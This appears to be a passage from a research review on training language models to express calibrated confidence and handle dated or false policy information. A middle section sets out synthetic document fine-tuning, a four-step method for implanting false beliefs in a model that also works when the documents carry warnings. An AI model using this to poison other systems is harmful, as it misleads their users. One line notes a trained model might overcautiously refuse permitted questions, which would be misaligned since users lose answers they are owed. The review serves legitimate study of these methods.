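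On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Policy questions would also be unfamiliar to a model trained this way, so 21 points is a better guide for an analyst than the 3 points measured on familiar questions.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 maths problems, the Brier term similarly reduced calibration error, from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar tests, although accuracy on the unfamiliar tests was slightly lower (50.9% against 52.5%). Starting with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on written examples of doubt reduced the error on unfamiliar tests further, to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%.

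Users can't get the same benefit just by prompting a model to consider its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model trained on the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combined reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

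Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. *Commit or Abstain?* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 legal questions where the model had to pick the right court holding or answer "none" if it wasn't listed. Calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023 and accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9%, but the rate of wrong picks also rose, from 21.8% to 38.1%. Before training, the model had answered "none" to most questions, including many where the right holding was listed. A law firm that worries most about wrong citations could set its own threshold, for instance by ignoring any pick where the trained model's confidence is below 90%.

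### Confidence in words

Policy summaries rarely give percentages, so readers depend on words such as "likely" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such words consistently. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences containing the same hedge. A model could pass without using hedges the way people do, for example by consistently using "perhaps" to mean 80% confidence.

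The models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions but less so across the 11 sets. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average confidence to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions, they were off by an average of 11 percentage points within the same set and 26 on a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were hard to tell apart because their average confidence levels typically varied by only about 8% of the mean, or roughly six points if the mean is 80%.

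Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it used.

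The range may be narrow partly because strong models answered most questions consistently, so there was little uncertainty to express. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each set, but a few unusual answers could produce that full range.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested how nine models put given probabilities into words. Each model saw 100 probabilities at a time, presented as if they came from another forecasting system. For each probability, it chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the phrases followed the order of the probabilities, with a deduction for phrases the model never used.

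GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on uncertainty. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, even when the prompt included the summary figures, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. All nine models tended to overstate the chance of an event compared with experts' use of the likelihood phrases, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average.

American intelligence analysts also have to distinguish likelihood from confidence, and these results suggest that GPT-5.4 is much better at putting likelihood into words. But the uncertainty test may have been too hard. Even the most uncertain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a person might reasonably have called all of them "somewhat certain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues graded the answers by the forecasts' variance instead of the underlying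 sample size.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's hedges closer to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and measured how much the answers agreed. They added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% agreement and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on these rewritten answers. They scored the match between hedges and confidence on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the model to express uncertainty without training it raised the score only to 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

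A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. A model whose training data ended in August 2025 might answer every time that New York's RAISE Act is awaiting the governor's decision, and this method would then teach it to call that "certain". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which adjusts hedges after a model has written its answer, similarly acknowledges that its hedges can be no better than the confidence estimate behind them.

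### Confidence in the text and confidence in the policy

Most of these methods need questions with known answers, which some policy questions don't have yet. One sentence about the Illinois audit duty can raise three questions.

| Question | When the answer is known |
|---|---|
| Does SB 315 contain an annual audit duty? | Now, from the text of the act |
| Is the duty in force on 6 December 2026? | Now, from its start date (it isn't) |
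| Will the duty begin on 1 January 2028 as planned? | In January 2028 |

A model might reasonably be 99% sure that an Illinois act requires annual audits from 2028, but only 80% sure that the audits will start on time. If it writes "Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 (99% confident)", the figure may be accurate for what the act says but too high for whether the audits will start on time. Training on trivia or maths doesn't teach a model to separate these two judgements. A policy tool should therefore ask the model for each figure separately, with a date attached to the forecast.

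Developers can train a model on the first two questions now, but they need similar forecasts with known outcomes to train it on the third.

### Learning from forecasts that have resolved

A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so developers can ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. They give the model only news from before the event, ask for a probability and score it against what happened. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right, because calibration shows only in aggregate, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Over thousands of questions, however, a model earns the best average score by giving honest probabilities.

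An early attempt, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and reported that it was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. A Qwen model seven times the size, without this training, scored 0.211 on the Brier measure.

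The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the questions. They say all the training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its weights came out in April 2025 and the test forecasts start in February, so the model could have already seen some of the outcomes. Its poor score before the researchers trained it suggests that it remembered few of them.

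The forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", which also works for questions about bills. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic, training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it about level with the best general models it was compared with. The gain was only 3 points when the model didn't have Mantic's research and forecasting tools. The training questions ran until December 2025, but the test tournament took place in the second quarter of that year, so news supplied with the later training questions could have revealed how some test events ended. The post doesn't mention a check for this.

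Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained Qwen3-8B to give both an answer and a probability. More than 40% of the questions they initially selected contained the answer, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse.

They also found a weakness in the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed. A model trained on it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. The p² formula helps explain why, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 points on average, which gives the model little reason to look for one. Chandak and colleagues added a further point for a right answer, which raises the average to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. This brings back the incentive to guess, but the model also gives its own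 estimate of how likely each guess is to be right. In policy work, someone might copy the guess into a briefing without that estimate.

The trained model's calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, so learning to forecast can improve calibration on questions that already have answers. Damani and colleagues tested their models only on questions with known answers, so their results don't show whether training on factual questions also improves calibration on forecasts.

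Even a good reward can fail because of a detail in the training method. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, studied GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 90%. Under the Brier score, raising the forecast slightly gains 0.2 points per unit if the event happens and loses 1.8 if it doesn't:

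Without division: 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0  
With division, which makes both effects about equal: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

The first result leaves the forecast at 90%, but the second pushes it towards certainty. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the division made forecasts overconfident but barely changed accuracy, so a developer checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Future-as-Label*, the Mantic model and the Ukraine example all omit the division.

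Ye and colleagues also trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. This worked better than training on one date per event, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities rather than from finding better evidence. The trained model still did worse than the prediction market. On a typical question, it gave the true outcome about two thirds as much probability as the market did.

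Bills would make a difficult training set because so few pass. A model could get a good Brier score by giving every bill the same low chance, without learning which ones are likely to pass. Questions about individual steps in the process, such as whether a committee will approve a bill by a certain date, would have more varied outcomes. Legislative records already contain the answers, and one bill could be used for questions on several dates.

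None of these rewards covers the wording of a policy summary. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A model could therefore learn to give a bill an accurate 40% chance of passing when asked, and still write "the bill will require audits" in a briefing.

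## Training on documents that are dated, doubtful or labelled false

Training a model to state honest percentages changes how it answers. It does little about what the model has already learned from bills, rumours and scenarios in its pretraining text. For each token in that text, pretraining software penalises the model according to how little probability it gave the token:

penalty = −log p(token | all earlier tokens)

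If the next word is "audits" and the model gave it a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 2.3, whether the sentence comes from an Illinois statute, a forum rumour or a scenario written for an exercise. The penalty depends only on that probability, not on whether the sentence is true or the policy is in force.

A model can still learn to tell these texts apart, because a heading such as "Scenario" changes which words are likely to follow. It is less clear whether the model learns only that a scenario contained the claims under the heading, or learns them as facts and repeats them when nobody has mentioned a scenario.

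### How researchers implant a claim

One way to find out is to train a model on claims known to be false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on generated documents written as though a chosen claim were true. For each claim, they followed four steps:

1. They wrote a description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting detail.
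2. A language model planned, wrote and revised about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, to predict the text of the mixture.

The researchers call a belief deep if the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this claim by asking it for smart-oven software and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim.

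Most implanted claims passed the first two kinds of test. Claims given only in a prompt also affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. More reasoning didn't help much. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of its reasoning.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. An ordinary probe classed most implanted claims as true. A stricter one, trained on a smaller model specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, gave these results:

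| Type of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | Usually |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Usually |

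The strict probe relied partly on a feature linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. The probe may also have picked up quirks of the synthetic writing, so its ability to detect implanted claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them.

False claims about policy are usually closer to the first two rows than to the last. The experiment included a case of overstated status, a false account of a 2022 vote in Kansas in which an abortion amendment narrowly passed. Voters had actually rejected it. After training, the model rated the synthetic documents about the vote as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

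### When the documents carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document. In the short version, they described the document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also identified the false parts. These warnings weakened the trained model's belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to its belief in more plausible ones. Before this training, the model easily recognised the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. During training, it either didn't use that ability or learned the claims anyway.

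Training the model to pretend did prevent belief. The researchers replaced the documents with example conversations, each beginning with a list of the false claims, a statement that they were false and an instruction to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this opening text afterwards, the model did not believe the claims.

The conversation format alone can't explain this, because conversations with only a warning still implanted the plausible claims. The instruction to pretend wasn't enough by itself either, since placing it at the top of a document prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly reduced belief in the others. The researchers think the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. Another possible reason is that the instruction already contained the facts, so the model could write the replies from the prompt without storing the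 facts.

An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger fits the second explanation. They trained models on documents that each followed a short tag stating the document's false claim. Whether the model's belief stayed tied to the tag depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. At the lowest of three rates, the model believed the claim when the tag was present, but without the tag it believed the claim no more than before training. At the two higher rates, it believed the claim even without the tag.

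A banner reading "Scenario" or "Draft" may therefore not stop a model from learning the contents as fact. The greatest risk is probably a scenario that describes an imaginary audit law in the past tense under a one-line warning, because it closely resembles the documents in the experiment. Most writing about bills is safer because it repeats the status in phrases such as "would require" and "if enacted". The label "draft" also differs from "false", because a draft can accurately state what a bill contains. Neither study tested labels of this kind, so their effect is unknown.

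Anyone who publishes scenarios can reduce the risk by marking them as scenarios within the sentences themselves, for example "In this scenario, Congress passes an audit law in 2027." Developers could remove unmarked scenarios from their training data, but filtering can work less well than expected, as Google DeepMind found when it deleted the examples that mentioned dates.

### How implanted claims differ from ordinary training data

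Each claim was supported by 40,000 synthetic documents averaging about 500 tokens, or some 20 million tokens in total. Few bills get nearly that many documents, but belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones, so many copies of one wrong news report might have a similar effect.

The synthetic documents also agreed with each other. News about a bill is often neither consistent nor direct, and the training data may include reports of both its passage and the governor's veto. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting a claim worked better when the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. How realistic the documents were mattered much less.

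Fine-tuning on a narrow subject has side effects too. Without precautions, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a marker reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Their method, which covered many facts and tied each to its tag, preserved most of that ability.

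These experiments show that a warning can fail when a model has been trained on thousands of documents asserting the same claim, but they don't measure how often a model would treat a bill as passed after seeing a few dozen articles in ordinary pretraining.

### Labelling documents by source

Source labels are easier to add than truth labels, because most web collections already record each page's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of pretraining, the model sees the site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. It learns to predict the document but not the address. The final 10% uses documents without addresses, so that the model also works without them. On a set of hard science questions, a model trained with addresses throughout scored 28.8%, the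 MeCo model scored 44.1%, and a model trained without addresses scored 42.7%.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests after MeCo training and 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training required 50% more text to match the MeCo score.

The addresses also gave users some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, but only 53.6% when it began with an address from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses could also help, so a user could change the model's answers by inventing a trustworthy-sounding site.

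Gao and colleagues investigated why the labels helped by replacing web addresses with scrambled codes or with topics chosen by a model. They concluded that the labels mainly group documents by source. A model could still learn what each group is like, but it doesn't need to recognise a respected name to benefit.

Grouping documents by website is of limited use for identifying their legal status. The California Legislature's site has the text of both SB 53, which became law, and SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. MeCo would give both the same label.

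Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. Five yes-or-no labels identified each string's grammar exactly, and the researchers included none, one, three or all five of them in half of the training examples. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and counted how often it finished the string grammatically.

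| Labels revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Models trained with detailed labels had trouble working out the grammar from a short prompt. They seem to have relied on the labels instead of learning to recognise early clues. If the same happened with policy documents, a model trained with source labels might be worse at recognising that an unlabelled search snippet came from a bill. However, the artificial strings are far simpler than language. These models also saw labelled and unlabelled examples throughout training, whereas MeCo removes the labels at the end.

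In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With full page addresses or detailed quality scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Broad quality or subject categories placed before the text made no noticeable difference.

These three studies measured training speed, test scores, offensive output and grammar, not calibrated trust in sources. Higuchi and colleagues also examined calibration, but only for predictions of symbols, which can't be true or false. The closest evidence on trust in sources comes from Slocum and colleagues, who rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known experts and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model adopted the claims about equally in each case. This fits the finding that models barely favour reliable news sites when they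 answer questions.

Researchers could directly test whether a model learns how much to trust each source by training it on two invented newsletters, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, along with later documents that reveal which reports were right. They would then ask the model about new claims that appeared in only one newsletter. If its trust were calibrated, its confidence would be close to 90% for claims from the first and 60% for claims from the second. Running the test with and without source labels would show whether labels help.

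### Teaching a model to criticise its use of later knowledge

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) describes temporal critique fine-tuning, a method for training a model to notice when an answer relies on information from after a set date. It uses two tasks. In the first, the model must give the exact date of an unexpected event while answering as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. In the second, it lists facts about a subject as someone could have known them on an earlier date. Including variations in the wording and position of the date instruction, the researchers had 9,072 examples of the first task and 5,268 of the second, and trained on 80% of them.

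Each training example contains a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer. GPT-5.4 writes a critique of the answer, explaining which parts break the cutoff and ending with a verdict of "right" or "wrong". The smaller model learns to write the same critique. During testing, it answers new questions without writing a critique first.

One critique concerns an answer that listed facts about the Tokyo Olympics as of 1 January 2020 and said the torch relay "began" on 26 March 2020. According to the critique, on 1 January one could only say that the relay was due to begin then. The relay didn't begin that day, because organisers had postponed the Games two days earlier. The answer had reported a plan as a completed event, which is the same error as reporting a scheduled policy as in force. GPT-5.4's instructions for the second task require it to separate planned events from completed ones,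 so the method already trains models to make a distinction that policy work needs.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.4 for comparison. "Leaked" means that the model used information from after the cutoff.

| Model and method | Event dates leaked | Listed facts leaked | Listed facts accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain prompt | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen, prompt with examples | 21.8% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
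| Qwen, trained on good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen, trained on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4, no added training | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |

The near-perfect result on event dates is less impressive than it looks because every event in that test happened after the cutoff, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would leak nothing. The critiques in the training data recommend that answer. Ding and colleagues scored only leakage on this task because giving the right date was itself the error, but they didn't test whether the model would still give dates it was allowed to know. An overly cautious model might refuse to say when a governor signed an old law.

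The lists of facts are better evidence. The trained model leaked less and was also more accurate, so it hadn't simply stopped answering. When the critiques checked only whether a fact was true, leakage rose to 22.0% and accuracy fell to 61.8%, about the same as with no training. The model therefore needed feedback about time as well as accuracy. Even with both, about one in seven of the facts it listed came from after the cutoff.

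The researchers tested only two Qwen models and didn't test legal questions. The method is also designed to make a model ignore later events, which suits forecasting tests on old bills but not a briefing about current law. For a briefing, a developer could keep the critique format but have each critique check whether a law is in force on a given date. Given the sentence "Illinois requires annual audits" and the date 6 December 2026, a good critique would explain that Illinois has enacted the requirement but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028. The training examples should also include sentences that correctly describe a law as in force, so that the model doesn't learn to dispute every such sentence.

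### Dates and legal status as labels

Developers can also limit what a model learns by training it only on text from before a set date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series of 26 models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. There is one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and its training text ends on 31 December of that year. The 2015 model can't have memorised the outcome of a 2016 vote unless later text slipped into its training data. An analyst could use such models to test forecasts without leakage, but models this small would forecast much less well than current ones.

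In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question with a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This reduced errors based on future knowledge by up to 15%, but it can also discard useful knowledge. If the last slice covers 2023 and 2024, the system would answer a question dated November 2024 using only text up to the end of 2022.

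You can't tell from a publication date whether a policy is in force. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, came closer to using legal status by building a database of 16 major Chinese statutes, in all their historical versions, that records when each article was in force. A search tool finds the date in the model's query and returns only the articles in force at that time.

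They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to use this tool and web search on 3,584 legal questions, of which 2,104 mentioned a year. The model earned a point only if its final answer was right. One task was to recite an article as it stood on a given date, so the model often got no point if it recited the newest version from memory.

The trained system beat the others in the comparison by 58 to 80% on matching the law to the right period. It consistently put a date in its queries, which other search systems rarely did. But the main result compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from having a dated database. The database contains only enacted law. A developer could add bills without a period of validity, and the tool would then never return them as law in force.

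The records needed for this kind of training already exist. The LexKairos test by Li and colleagues includes the start dates and in-force status of Chinese statutes, and American legislatures publish the history of their bills. No published study appears to have used these records to label pretraining documents as proposed, passed or in force.

The label's position would matter. In *Beyond URLs*, some labels also sped up training when they came after the document and the model had to predict them. A status label in that position would train the model to infer a bill's status from its wording, which might avoid the weakness with short prompts. The label would also need a date, because "passed, not signed" was right for the Illinois bill in June 2026 but wrong by the end of July.
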